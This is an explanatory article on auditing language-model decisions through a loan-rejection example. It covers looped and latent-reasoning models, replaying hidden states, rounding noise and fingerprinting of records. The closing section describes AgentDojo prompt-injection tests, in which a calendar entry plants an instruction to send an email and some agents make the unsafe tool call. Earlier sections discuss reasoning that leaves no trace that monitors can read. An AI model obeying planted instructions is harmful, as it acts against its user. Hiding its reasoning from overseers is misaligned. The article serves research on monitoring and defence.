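Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, reached a similar conclusion by intervening on four Gemma and Llama models. In their example, Box R contains a rabbit and Box S a sock, and the model reads an instruction to swap them before it is asked what is in Box R. The models kept the original pairings after the swap rather than updating them to put the sock in Box R. When the question came, they used the swap to redirect the search from Box R to Box S, and retrieved "sock" from where the text first mentioned it. In one Gemma model, 38 of the 672 attention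 heads were enough to answer correctly 89% of the time, compared with 34% for randomly chosen sets of the same size.

The arithmetic problems give a comparable result when the model has to answer without writing its steps. Merin took pairs of problems that Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly and replaced the states in one problem with those from the other, in every layer, at all five positions between the equation for B and the token before the answer. If those positions carried B, the model should have combined the new value of B with the other number in its own problem. It did so in at most 0.3% of pairs. When Merin instead replaced the states at one of the digits that B depends on, the answer changed as predicted in 88% to 90% of pairs. The model was reading the original digits late, and there was no sign that it had passed on B alone as a finished value.

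This agrees with Kudo and colleagues' conclusion about B, although their probes couldn't have established it. It doesn't completely prove that nothing is carried forward. In another test, where the two problems had different final answers, the same replacement produced the other problem's answer in about 8% of pairs, so something that affects the answer sometimes passes through those positions, mostly at the equals sign just before the answer. When the model does write out its steps, Merin's tests can't show whether it already holds B beforehand.

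In cases like these, the running record probably never existed, so compression did not erase it. A powerful enough probe can still produce one. *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (Liu, 2026) uses stories in which people pick up objects and carry them from room to room. A linear probe on Qwen2.5-7B's state at the end of each sentence located the objects correctly 42.0% of the time. Liu then built a decoder that tracks where each person is and who holds each object, and applies the rule that a held object moves with its holder. This decoder was correct 98.1% of the time.

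The same decoder did equally well without the model's reasoning. It scored 98.5% when Liu gave it only each sentence's word embeddings, before any layer had processed them, so the decoder was following the story on its own. Applied to a loan file with a year of transactions, a tool like this could give an auditor accurate monthly balances even if the model that rejected the applicant had never calculated any of them.

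## What is lost when a model reasons by overwriting its own state?

When an ordinary transformer writes out the savings check, the hidden states at that line don't change afterward, so an auditor can go back to them. Some newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. A looped transformer applies the same block of layers several times before it produces a token, and each pass replaces the hidden state at every position. Such a model could compare the applicant's savings with the $15,000 minimum on one pass and combine the three rules on a later one, without either step appearing in the text.

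*Learning from Recurrence* (2026) describes the design as one core applied repeatedly to an evolving state. Many versions also feed the original input back in each time, so that

state after pass r = block(state after pass r − 1 + input).

An ordinary transformer also changes the state at a position from one layer to the next. A 48-layer block run four times amounts to a 192-layer network that uses each layer's weights four times. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) studied a model built this way and found no sign of the repetition in how its layers affect the final output. Looping therefore doesn't destroy information any differently than ordinary layers do. But it fits more steps between one written word and the next, so fewer steps have to be written out.

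Other models leave out the text without overwriting anything. They feed the final hidden state at one position back in as the next input, where an ordinary model would choose a word and feed that in. Each step has its own position, but the log contains no words for it.

### A task with a known answer at every pass

In *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues tested what happens to intermediate results when a model overwrites its state. They used Mealy machines, which read one input at a time. After each input, the machine moves to a new state and gives an output, following a fixed table.

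A loan account can work like this. Suppose an account is current, late or in default. A missed payment moves it one step toward default, and a payment moves it one step back. The lender sends a letter if the account is in default before or after the payment date. An account that starts out current might have this history:

| Month | Payment | Status afterwards | Letter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Missed | Late | No |
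| 2 | Missed | Default | Yes |
| 3 | Paid | Late | Yes |
| 4 | Paid | Current | No |

The final answer is that the account is current, but an auditor may care more about month 2.

Zhou and colleagues generated their machines at random, with 4, 6 or 8 states and arbitrary symbols instead of words like "late". The model reads the machine's table and a sequence of inputs, and has to give the status and the output after each input. A simulator supplies the correct answer at every position. The network is tiny, with a two-layer block and 128 numbers per hidden state. In the main experiments it makes one pass per input, so a sequence of 32 inputs takes 32 passes.

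The trained models work through the sequence one input at a time. The answer at position 8 first becomes correct on pass 8, the answer at position 9 on pass 9, and so on.

### Training decides which answers stay readable

The researchers varied which answers training checked at the end of a run. They then tested the models on 32-input sequences and let them continue past the point where training had stopped.

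| What training checked | Last answer correct, pass 32 | Last answer correct, pass 64 | All 32 answers correct, pass 32 | All 32 answers correct, pass 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the last answer | 100% | 22.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Every answer | 100% | 94.3% | 100% | 74.3% |
| One answer per sequence, chosen at random | 100% | 99.8% | 100% | 96.0% |
| Only the last answer, after a varying number of passes | 100% | 97.9% | 74.1% | 29.6% |

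Models trained only on the last answer always got it right at pass 32. One pass later they were right 61% of the time, and by pass 64 only 22%. A lender would normally stop the model at pass 32, so this decline might never affect a verdict. The 0% in the same row matters more to an auditor, because it means that at pass 32 no test sequence had all 32 answers still readable. Each answer had been correct on its own pass, but the early ones could no longer be read.

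The training explains why. It included shorter sequences, so the answer at position 8 had to be right on pass 8 whenever a sequence ended there. Nothing required that answer to remain readable on pass 32 of a longer sequence. Checking one random position per sequence adds this requirement without checking more answers. (The experiment doesn't show that random checking beats checking every answer. Each figure averages three models, and a single model accounts for most of the decline in the second row.)

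A looped loan model trained only on verdicts might likewise compute the savings result without keeping it readable. To make the result last, the lender could check it on some training examples, but it would need the correct savings result for each of them. *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (2026) also finds that how a looped model's states settle depends on training pressure, not on looping itself.

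Varying the number of passes during training is less useful for audits. Huginn's developers trained their open looped language model this way, and *Learning from Recurrence* uses the same method. In Zhou and colleagues' task, this kept the last answer readable far beyond the trained number of passes but preserved many fewer complete sets of intermediate answers. A language model trained this way might therefore keep the same final answer over further passes while losing the intermediate reasoning behind it.

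"Readable" here means readable by the model's own output layer. The faded answers may still be present in a form that layer can't use, and Zhou and colleagues say their tests do not show that the answers were erased. The answers are easy to keep by storing each one outside the model on the pass where it first appears. When the researchers did this, all 32 answers were correct for every test sequence in the twelve models they checked first.

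An auditor of a looped model therefore needs the state after every pass, either saved during the run or regenerated afterwards. Wang and Reid warn that standard recording software silently keeps only the last pass, since the same layers run again each time. The resulting file would look complete even though it lacks the earlier states.

### Swapping one state for another

Zhou and colleagues tested whether the model uses its intermediate answers by swapping hidden states between runs, as Merin did with the arithmetic problems. For example, two customers might make the same payments from month 3 onward, but after month 2 the first was in default and the second was current. If the model relies on the hidden state at month 2, copying that state from the first customer's run into the second's should make the second run's later answers follow the first customer's account.

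For 256 pairs of sequences, the researchers copied the state at position 8 on pass 8 from one sequence's run into the other's. In 237 pairs, the two sequences continued differently, so the output showed which one the model was following. In all 237, each of ten models followed the sequence the copied state came from, with every status and output correct from position 9 to position 32. Copying a state back into its own run changed nothing. The rest of the computation therefore depends on that state. The test doesn't show which of the state's 128 numbers matter, because the researchers replaced them all at once.

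The researchers read each answer on the pass where it first appeared. When they instead read all the answers at pass 32, at most one of the 237 pairs matched in any model. The models had used the swapped state, but the answers that showed this were no longer readable by then. An auditor who ran the same test and looked only at the end could easily conclude that the state had no influence.

Even in models that keep their answers, an old state may not work like a fresh one. In the models trained on every answer, the answer at position 16 was still perfectly readable on pass 20. Swapping in the other run's state on pass 16 redirected the next position 94.6% of the time, but swapping in its pass-20 state never did. This was partly because the next position's own state had changed by then. When the researchers also reset that position to its own pass-16 state, a pass-16 state from the other run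 worked again, at 94.6%. A pass-20 state still scored only 26.3%, about the same as resetting the position without swapping anything, although the output layer produced the same correct answer from both states.

### Freezing a state when its answer appears

To save time, some looped models stop updating a position once it seems finished. Huginn, for example, can stop once successive passes give nearly the same output. Zhou and colleagues tested stopping at the earliest point that might be safe. They recorded each position's state on the pass where its answer first became readable, and restored that state after every later pass.

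Freezing reduced accuracy on the last answer from 100% to 4.1% in the models trained on one random answer, and to 6.3% in those trained with a varying number of passes. Without freezing, both groups kept nearly all their last answers. Delaying the freeze by two passes brought the random-answer models back to 99.8%, while the others needed a delay of four passes to recover.

The errors began at position 3, which on pass 3 reads the state at position 1. That state had missed only its pass-2 update, but in the models trained only on the last answer, this cut accuracy at position 3 to 68%, and the errors then built up along the sequence. So a reader can get the right answer from a state a few passes before later steps can use it. Chun and colleagues similarly found results that a probe could read but that weren't arranged for immediate use. The cause is unclear, but the network has no separate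 signal for position or pass number, so its states may also carry timing information that freezing disrupts.

The same thing happened in a maze-solving network that Bansal and colleagues released in 2022. The network processes an image of a maze repeatedly, and its designers trained it to preserve a correct solution through further passes. It solved all 32 small test mazes at every pass from 25 to 120. When Zhou and colleagues froze each pixel's state as soon as its answer stopped changing, the network solved none. It solved 28 when they froze each state two passes later, and all 32 when they froze it four passes later.

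This check is useful because it uses a different design and task, but it covers one network and 32 mazes of that size. The main experiments use small networks and an artificial task in which each answer appears on a predictable pass. Nobody knows on which pass a language model reading a loan file would produce each answer, and the percentages would probably be different.

### What researchers can read in looped language models

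Wang and Reid examined two looped language models. Ouro-2.6B runs all 48 of its layers four times. Its developers trained it to give a usable answer at the end of every pass. Huginn, which has 3.5 billion weights, repeats a core of four layers and receives the input again on each pass. It repeated the core 16 times in these tests. Its developers trained only the final output.

To read a state partway through a run, Wang and Reid measured how a small change in it affects a later state, averaged over 1,000 texts. They used that average to carry the intermediate state forward to a point where the model's output layer can turn it into words. When they carried Ouro's states to the end of the run, passes 1 to 3 seemed to contain only punctuation, but they could read concepts from those passes when they carried each state only to the end of its own pass.

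One test prompt was "Fact: The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is". In Ouro's first pass, the readout gave words such as "boots" and "footwear". By the second pass it gave "Italy", which appears nowhere in the prompt. On a similar question, about the currency before 2002, Ouro correctly answered the lira. The readout detected "euro" in 259 places during the second pass and in fewer later, while "Italy" rose from 177 places to 390. So the passes showed both the fact that led to the answer and an alternative that Ouro did not give. Huginn wrongly answered the euro. Words for Italy or its currency appeared in only 5 places across its whole run, which suggests that it never identified the country.

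The two models also maintain their results differently, which affects how an auditor should test them. Ouro rebuilds "Italy" on every pass. If an auditor deleted the concept from only one pass, the next pass would tend to restore it, and the answer might not change even though the model relies on the concept. Wang and Reid had to continue their edits through all the remaining passes.

Huginn recomputes its answer on each pass instead of storing it. An answer such as "Tokyo" could be readable from the second or third pass to the sixteenth, but when Wang and Reid cut off the repeated input halfway through, the answer became unreadable almost at once. When they replaced the input with one that differed by a single word, the model switched to the new input's answer in all 30 tests, even with only a few passes left. A result that an auditor reads on pass 14 is therefore evidence about the last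 couple of passes, not a record of pass 2.

These readings depend heavily on the method. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, earlier found only limited evidence of readable reasoning steps in Huginn, and their results changed with the layer and the decoder. Wang and Reid's method reads single concepts well, but an auditor given a list such as "Italy" and "euro" must still work out how the model got from one to the other.

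### Reasoning in vectors instead of words

Coconut and CODI train a model to feed its hidden states back in as inputs. The model learns from written solutions and ends up using a short series of vectors in place of the written steps. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) applied both methods to GPT-2-small and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, with six reasoning vectors per problem.

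Researchers translated each vector into the ten vocabulary items closest to it and searched those items for the steps of a known solution. One problem asks how long someone spent on 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. The top items included 30, then 40, then 70, which are the two subtotals and the answer. The researchers found a complete valid solution in 65% to 93% of the arithmetic problems that the models got right, depending on the model, and in 24% to 36% of those they got wrong. Solutions to unrelated problems turned up at most 8% of the time, so chance matches alone don't explain these rates.

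Most of these solutions relied on numbers from the question. In three of the four models, the vectors mainly held results, and the search succeeded in only 8% to 17% of correct cases when every number had to come from the vectors.

An auditor rarely has a known solution to look for, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe also built solutions from the vectors themselves. They checked each proposed step by changing a number in the question and seeing whether the result in the vector changed to match. They found a complete solution for 93% of correct answers from GPT-2-small trained with Coconut when each step had to pass one of three such checks, and for 67% when each had to pass all three. They caution that this doesn't prove the model used the steps.

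On two logic tasks, the models nearly always gave the same answer without any reasoning vectors, so steps decoded from those vectors would have explained very little about how the models reached their answers. The arithmetic results may also be unusually good because the models learned from written steps. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports that a simple linear map can turn such vectors back into written steps in models of up to 8 billion weights. A model that learned to reason in vectors during pretraining might not organise them around anything a person would write.

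### Looping in commercial models

Developers have started to release looped models. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) presents an open model that runs its middle layers three times per token. The company also released a research version with an adjustable number of passes. It measured the longest task, in human working time, that the model could do without writing any reasoning. This rose from 16 seconds with one pass to 37 seconds with three. A person could probably compare three figures with three thresholds in that time, so a model like this might screen the loan applicant without writing out a single check. When the research version did write its reasoning, the text got shorter with more passes but stayed legible.

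OpenAI may be using the technique on a larger scale. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) describes a news report, based on an anonymous source, that the company built its Astra model as a looped transformer. OpenAI's chief scientist did not deny it, but said the model's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. In December, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) still called Astra "reportedly" looped.

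*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a LessWrong post, argues that total depth matters more than looping, so a 32-layer model run twice is no harder to monitor than a 64-layer model run once. It also raises the concern that a developer could later increase the number of passes very easily. The benefit of extra passes depends on how the model was trained. Zhou and colleagues' models got worse beyond the number of passes they were trained for, some of them immediately. The Thinking Machines research model, however, kept improving on a test of step-by-step reasoning up to ten passes, twice the number used in its training.

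Models that weren't designed for hidden reasoning can also do it. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) found that frontier models can already do consequential computation that leaves no interpretable trace in their output.

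## Can an auditor rebuild the internal states afterwards?

A lender that kept the text of a decision but not the hidden states may still be able to get them back, by running the same model over the same text again. This technique, replay, is different from putting the question to the model a second time. In a replay the model doesn't choose any words, because the auditor supplies all of them, including the ones the model wrote originally. For the rejected loan application, it works like this:

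1. Load the weights that the lender was using on the day of the decision.
2. Feed in the recorded tokens in their original order: the instructions, the loan file, the model's reasoning and the verdict.
3. Compute every layer at every position. No position can attend to later ones, so the savings line receives the same input as it did originally.
4. Read the hidden state where the step took place, for example at the token just before the model wrote that the savings fell short.

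A replay has the whole text from the start, so it can process the tokens together, whereas the original run had to produce its answer one token at a time. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports a throughput gain of three to five times.

Replay resolves much of the concern about erasure because it regenerates the states at the position where the model worked out the savings result, no matter how much that result fades later. The auditor can also change a value partway through a replay and see whether the verdict changes, which a stored copy of the states doesn't allow. Replay can't recover a result that the model never computed.

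### What the lender has to keep

A hidden state depends on the weights and on everything the model could attend to at that point, so the lender needs records of both, and of a few settings that affect the arithmetic.

The replay has to use the exact version of the weights that made the decision. If the vendor has updated the model since, the replay produces the states of a different model, and those states will look just as plausible. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of AI trading agents, notes that an auditor who reruns a decision and gets a different answer can't tell whether the cause was sampling, a changed model version or a changed input. The survey therefore recommends including the version and configuration in the record.

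The token sequence has to include the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), any reasoning hidden from the user, and the results of any tools the model called. Without the hidden reasoning, the position where the model checked the savings doesn't exist in the replay. The auditor could ask the model to reason again, but the new reasoning might not match what led to the rejection. Tool results have to be included because repeating a lookup can return something different. If the model looked up the applicant's credit score, the same lookup six months later might return 690 instead of 730. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) recommend replaying recorded tool outputs for this reason, and also freezing the exact context that the software assembled for the model.

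Saving the tokens is safer than saving the text, because a tokenizer can divide the same text in more than one way. For example, the model might have written "savings" as two tokens where the tokenizer would use one. Such mismatches are rare. *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?* (2026) re-encoded 2,048 saved answers in each of several settings, and in nearly all settings at most 0.39% of the answers produced different tokens. The exceptions were 4.1% and 5.2%, both for a small Qwen model on school mathematics.

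Software that reformats a conversation is a bigger problem. In the same paper's constructed cases, reapplying a chat template, which marks who is speaking, changed the text in four of six, and rewriting a tool call in standard form changed it in nine of nine. *T1* (2026), which describes training an agent for command-line tasks, reports that some templates drop the model's earlier reasoning and that rewritten tool calls can come back with different spacing. *ProRL Agent* (2026) avoids the problem during training by passing along the original token identifiers and never re-encoding them.

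When only the text survives, a recorded token count can help an auditor rebuild the original prompt. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) rebuilt an agent's prompts from saved messages, then chose the reconstruction whose length matched the logged count. This check would reveal a missing block of reasoning, but not a word swapped for another with the same number of tokens.

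The lender also needs a record of what the software removed from the model's input or key-value cache before the verdict. If the software replaced the loan file with a summary, replaying the original file would produce states that the model never had. If the software evicted the savings line from the cache, the position where the model wrote "rejected" could not attend to that line during the decision, but it could in an ordinary replay. A probe of the replay might then find the savings result at that position, even though it was missing there originally.

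The number format matters too. Of the two common 16-bit formats, float16 is more precise, but bfloat16 can represent far larger numbers. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) ran Google's Gemma-3-4B in float16, and some values exceeded the format's limit of 65,504. Every hidden state recorded from the middle of the model onward came out as "not a number". That failure is easier for an auditor to notice than a replay that uses 16 bits when the lender stored its cache in 8.

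To rebuild the internal states of a mixture-of-experts model, an auditor also needs a record of which parts of the model processed each token. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. If two experts are nearly tied, a rounding error can change the choice, and different weights then process the token. In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated answers to 2,048 mathematics problems with a 30-billion-weight Qwen model, then ran the same tokens through the model again in different software. About 10% of the routers picked different experts, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer.

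An auditor who uses the lender's own software should see fewer changes than that. The auditor can also remove them by saving the original choices of expert and imposing them on the rerun. When Ma, Zhang and colleagues did this, the divergence between the two programs' token probabilities halved, to nearly the level of a model without experts. The record is fairly small. *T1* gives 1,536 bytes per token for a model with 48 layers and eight chosen experts in each. The record is most useful when experts have limited capacity. Karvonen and colleagues note that the choice of expert can then depend on other requests the server is processing, which replaying one loan file can't reproduce.

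### Saving states or regenerating them

Llama-3-70B has 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per hidden state. At two bytes per number, saving one state per layer takes

80 × 8,192 × 2 = 1,310,720 bytes per token,

or about 1.31 MB. A million tokens take 1.31 TB. The identifiers of those million tokens, at four bytes each, take about 4 MB. The table shows what this means for a lender whose loan files and answers average 2,000 tokens.

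| What the lender saves | One application | A million applications |
|---|---|---|
| Every layer at every position | 2.62 GB | 2,620 TB |
| Four layers at ten positions | 655 KB | 655 GB |
| Token identifiers | 8 KB | 8 GB |

The last row leaves out the weights. These take about 140 GB for a model with 70 billion weights, but the lender needs only one copy for each version of the model.

Saving everything gives the auditor the actual numbers from the decision, so the auditor doesn't have to trust a reconstruction. But "everything" here means only the state after each layer. The researchers who matched token counts wanted values from inside the MLPs, where each layer of their models has 27,648 numbers per token. Even for their own experiments, they kept running totals instead of storing these values.

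Saving selected states is feasible, but the lender has to guess what an auditor will ask. In *Exposure Is Not Commitment*, Sinha (2026) studied agents that read untrusted documents and then call tools. He saved the state at the last token before each decision point, and only from one layer, because the tool he used to translate states into words works only at that layer. If the lender did the same just before each verdict, its records would omit the savings check, which happened earlier in the text.

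With replay, the auditor can choose the layer and position after the complaint arrives, and needs to run computation only for the cases under review. The sensible policy that uses the fewest resources is probably to save token identifiers for every application, along with a few states from the original run. The auditor can compare those states with the replayed ones to check whether the replay worked.

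### Why a rerun gives slightly different numbers

Even with perfect records, the replayed states usually differ a little from the originals. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. In an extreme example from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

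A hidden state is computed from many long sums. Graphics processors split these sums into parts to save time, and the split depends on the batch size, which is the number of requests the server is processing together. The applicant's file might have shared a batch with 40 others, while the auditor's replay runs alone, so the replay may give a different hidden state. The same batch gives the same result every time, but the auditor would have to know the original batch to repeat it.

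These differences can grow when a model writes freely. Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, always taking the most probable next token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". From that point the model was continuing two different texts. The text can't diverge this way in a replay, because the auditor supplies the tokens.

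Replay itself introduces differences, because it processes together the tokens that the model originally produced one by one. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) generated an answer, fed the same tokens back in, and compared the model's scores for every possible next token across the two runs. With the ordinary settings of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, only 53 of 384 sets of scores from Llama-3.1-8B matched to the last bit.

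### Making reruns exact

A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a graphics processor. Batch-invariant kernels add numbers in the same order however many requests the server is handling, so their results don't depend on batch size. With them, all 1,000 of the Feynman answers were identical. These kernels are slower because they give up some ways of dividing the work. Thinking Machines Lab's test workload took 26 seconds with vLLM's default settings and 42 seconds with the lab's faster deterministic version. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that its own batch-invariant kernels add very little overhead, so careful engineering may remove most of the slowdown.

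Batch invariance doesn't guarantee an exact replay. In tests by Qin and colleagues, vLLM's batch-invariant mode matched all 384 sets of scores on Llama-3.1-8B, but only 5 or 192 on Gemma-3-4B, depending on the attention software. Their own system, Vosti, matched every comparison on seven models, and they proved mathematically that its scheduling and cache don't affect the scores. Vosti is slower than vLLM's default mode.

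*LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reduces the overhead by checking only the requests that need exact reruns. The model first writes a few dozen tokens at full speed. The system then runs those tokens through the model again in a batch of fixed size, so the sums always follow the same order. If the second pass chooses the same tokens, the system releases them. If not, it keeps the tokens up to the first disagreement, adds the second pass's choice and continues from there. It also replaces the cache entries from the fast run with those from the second pass, because the states can differ slightly even when the tokens match.

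In one test, a server ran 11 requests together, and only one needed a guarantee that a rerun would match exactly. The server produced 931 tokens per second with no guarantee, 911 with LLM-42, and 415 with a standard deterministic mode, which slowed all 11 requests. A lender could therefore request the guarantee for its loan decisions but not for its customer-service chats. When every request needed the guarantee, LLM-42 recomputed up to 11% of tokens.

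The lender must have one of these systems running when it makes the decision, since an auditor can't add it afterwards. The auditor also needs the same type of processor and the same software version the lender used. Thinking Machines Lab notes that a calculation that always gives the same result on one machine may give a different result on other hardware.

### Checking a record despite the noise

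If an exact rerun isn't possible, the auditor needs some other way to tell whether the saved tokens and weights are the right ones. Karvonen and colleagues developed a method for this, called Token-DiFR. It relies on the way many systems choose words. The model gives each possible token i a score ℓᵢ. The software adds a random number gᵢ, multiplied by the temperature T, which sets how much chance affects the choice. It then picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, so an auditor who has the seed can generate them again. For each token in the record, the auditor calculates

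gap = highest total − total of the recorded token.

If the rerun would pick the recorded token, the gap is zero. Suppose the recorded token is "below", which has a total of 14.18 in the rerun, but "under" comes first with 14.20. Rounding could easily explain that gap of 0.02. If "below" had a total of 9, rounding would be a very unlikely explanation, and the auditor should suspect a different model, a different prompt or an altered record. In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly.

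A single token is weak evidence, so the auditor averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with known honest runs. In tests on three models, 300 tokens were enough to detect that a provider had secretly used 4-bit weights. Detecting an 8-bit cache typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, more than a single loan decision is likely to contain, though the auditor could pool many applications. Small changes were harder to detect in the one mixture-of-experts model when the auditor's hardware differed from the provider's.

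A second version, Activation-DiFR, compares hidden states instead. During the original run, the provider multiplies each state by a fixed random matrix, which reduces thousands of numbers to a few, and saves the result as a fingerprint. The auditor does the same in the replay and measures the distance between the two fingerprints. This method detected 4-bit weights from only two tokens. On matching hardware, fingerprints that could detect an 8-bit cache averaged less than one byte per token, because the provider can skip most positions.

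However, fingerprints show only that the model produces these states when given this text, not that the model wrote the text. A lender could write a respectable explanation about savings, run it through the real model and save valid fingerprints. This is harder to do with Token-DiFR, because the recorded tokens must also match the ones the model would have sampled with the seed.

### How much noise would change the auditor's reading?

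The best available evidence comes from Khatri, who trained 768 probes to classify film reviews or detect spam from the hidden states of three models with 4 to 8 billion weights. He then varied the batch size or number format and counted how many of the probes' individual classifications changed.

| What the probe read | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| The end of the prompt | 0.076% |
| The 20th generated token, where the tokens Khatri checked matched | 0.15% |
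| The 20th generated token, where they differed | 12.9% |

A replay keeps the text the same, so its results should resemble the first two rows. If the model answers again instead, the text may change, and the results could resemble the third row. With bfloat16, changing only the batch size made a quarter of the runs diverge by the 20th token. In 32-bit arithmetic, changing the batch size changed none of the verdicts in 201,960 comparisons.

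The same bfloat16 noise changed the model's first generated token in 2.1% of cases, but changed a probe's verdict at the end of the prompt in only 0.14%. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) found that token probabilities vary most between runs when they lie between 0.1 and 0.9. If the lender's model was almost evenly split between "approved" and "rejected", the applicant's result might have depended on how busy the server was. So if an auditor runs the prompt again and gets an approval, that doesn't show that the replayed states are wrong.

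The noise is small, which helps explain why probes still work despite it. In Llama-3.1-8B, changing the batch size under bfloat16 typically moved a hidden state by about 1.3% of its length. If that movement were spread evenly over the state's 4,096 dimensions, the movement along any one direction would be about 1.3%/√4096, or 0.02% of the state's length. A linear probe measures the state along one direction, so the noise shouldn't change its answer if the states for the two answers are much further apart than that along the probe's direction. In practice, Khatri found more noise in the directions where the states already vary most.

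Most of the verdicts that changed were already borderline. Sinha saw something similar when he moved a probe to different hardware, where two borderline cases in a set of 60 changed. An auditor should therefore be wary of a probe that puts "savings rule not met" at 51%. A simple precaution is to replay the case at several batch sizes and see how much the probe's reading changes. Khatri's measurements suggest that each batch size acts as a new random sample of rounding error, so the spread of readings gives a rough margin of error.

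These were easy classification tasks, though, and nobody seems to have measured how much a probe's reading changes between writing and replay. Qin and colleagues checked only whether the scores matched exactly. Nobody seems to have made such measurements for subtler methods either, such as Merin's minimal-pair probes, which look for a much smaller effect than the difference between spam and ordinary messages. It is also not known how often rounding noise would change the outcome when an auditor edits a hidden state to test whether the savings result affected the verdict.

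### Who can run a replay

Rebuilding the internal states requires the model's weights. If the lender runs an open model on its own servers and hands over its logs, an outside auditor can download the same version and replay the case. The developer of a closed model can do the same internally. But a lender that uses a closed model through an online service has no weights to give the auditor and may never have received the model's hidden reasoning.

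An outsider without the model's weights can only send the text again and look at the new answer. This reveals no hidden states, and the service may have changed the model in the meantime. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their methods can't help in this case.

Zero-knowledge proofs could let a developer prove that it ran a computation correctly without revealing the weights. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that one such system would need 23 days of preparation and then about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-weight model. For now, it is more practical for the developer to run the replay itself while an independent examiner checks the weights, the tokens and any saved fingerprints. If the developer refuses, the applicant's auditor has only whatever text the lender kept.

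## What can be read from rebuilt states about a decision?

After a replay rebuilds the hidden states, an auditor still has to work out what they mean. A probe might detect that the loan file mentions the applicant's age. Detecting that the model is about to reject the applicant would be stronger evidence, but neither finding shows that age was the reason. Sinha measured the gap between detecting information in the input and detecting the model's next action in agents, which are language models that act by calling tools such as email.

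### Detecting an attack and predicting the response

Agents are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read. In one case, a user asks when their next yoga class is, and a calendar entry contains an instruction to send an email first. The agent may follow the instruction or ignore it. Sinha calls the presence of the planted text "exposure" and the unsafe tool call the model then makes "commitment".

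The cases came from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office tasks. Pairing 40 user tasks with six attacks gave 240 attacked cases, and another 40 cases contained no attack. Qwen2.5-7B made an unsafe tool call in 141 of the attacked cases and resisted the attack in the other 99. Sinha captured hidden states after the model read the untrusted text, before it chose a tool and before the tool ran. He used only states from the first two points to test for early warning.

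The scores below are AUROCs. An AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen positive case, such as one where the model obeys, above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Sinha first trained a probe to separate the 141 unsafe cases from the rest. It flagged every unsafe action in advance, but it also flagged all 99 attacked cases in which the model resisted. Among the cases that ended safely, it separated attacked from clean ones with a perfect score of 1.000. It scored only 0.672 at predicting which attacks would succeed.

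The comparison group explains much of this. The probe compares each state with the average unsafe state and the average state of the rest. Let u be the average state for unsafe cases, r for attacked cases where the model resisted, and c for clean cases. The comparison group contained 99 resisted attacks and 40 clean cases, so the difference between the two averages is

u − (99r + 40c)/139 = (u − r) + (40/139)(r − c).

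The first term on the right separates obeying from resisting, and the second separates attacked cases from clean ones. If planted text changes the state a lot, the second term can dominate even though its weight is only 0.29.

Leaving the clean cases out of training removes that term. The same kind of probe then scored 0.763 at predicting the coming action, and a logistic probe, which learns a weight for each number in the state, scored 0.853. On these figures, the choice of training cases accounts for only half of the improvement and the better classifier for the rest, although Sinha calls the choice of training cases the dominant bottleneck.

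A classifier given only the words and word pairs in the visible prompt did just as well as the probe, scoring 0.855. The probe had found a real warning of the unsafe action, but finding it didn't require access to the model's internals.

Sinha repeated the test on Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B. The figures in brackets are for user tasks absent from the training data, so a classifier can't succeed by recognising the task.

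| Model | Mixed training: is an attack present? | Mixed training: will the model obey? | Trained on attacked cases: will it obey? | Text classifier: will it obey? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.000 | 0.672 | 0.853 (0.795) | 0.855 (0.780) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.282 | 0.835 | 0.896 (0.856) | 0.945 (0.806) |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.957 | 0.785 | 0.912 (0.905) | 0.921 (0.905) |

The same mixed training produced probes that detected different things in each model. Qwen's mainly detected attacks, and OLMo-2's detected both the attack and the coming action. Mistral's predicted the action fairly well but tended to rate clean cases as more dangerous than attacks the model resisted, which is why its first score is below 0.5. On OLMo-2, changing the training cases raised the original kind of probe's score only from 0.785 to 0.792, and almost all of the gain came from switching to the logistic probe.

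Even 0.853 is modest for an auditor with a single complaint. When the logistic probe caught 90% of Qwen's unsafe actions, it also flagged 34% of the attacks that the model resisted. Sinha argues that hidden states are most useful where the visible text is missing or sanitized. That advantage rarely applies to rebuilt states, because the auditor needs the full text to rebuild them.

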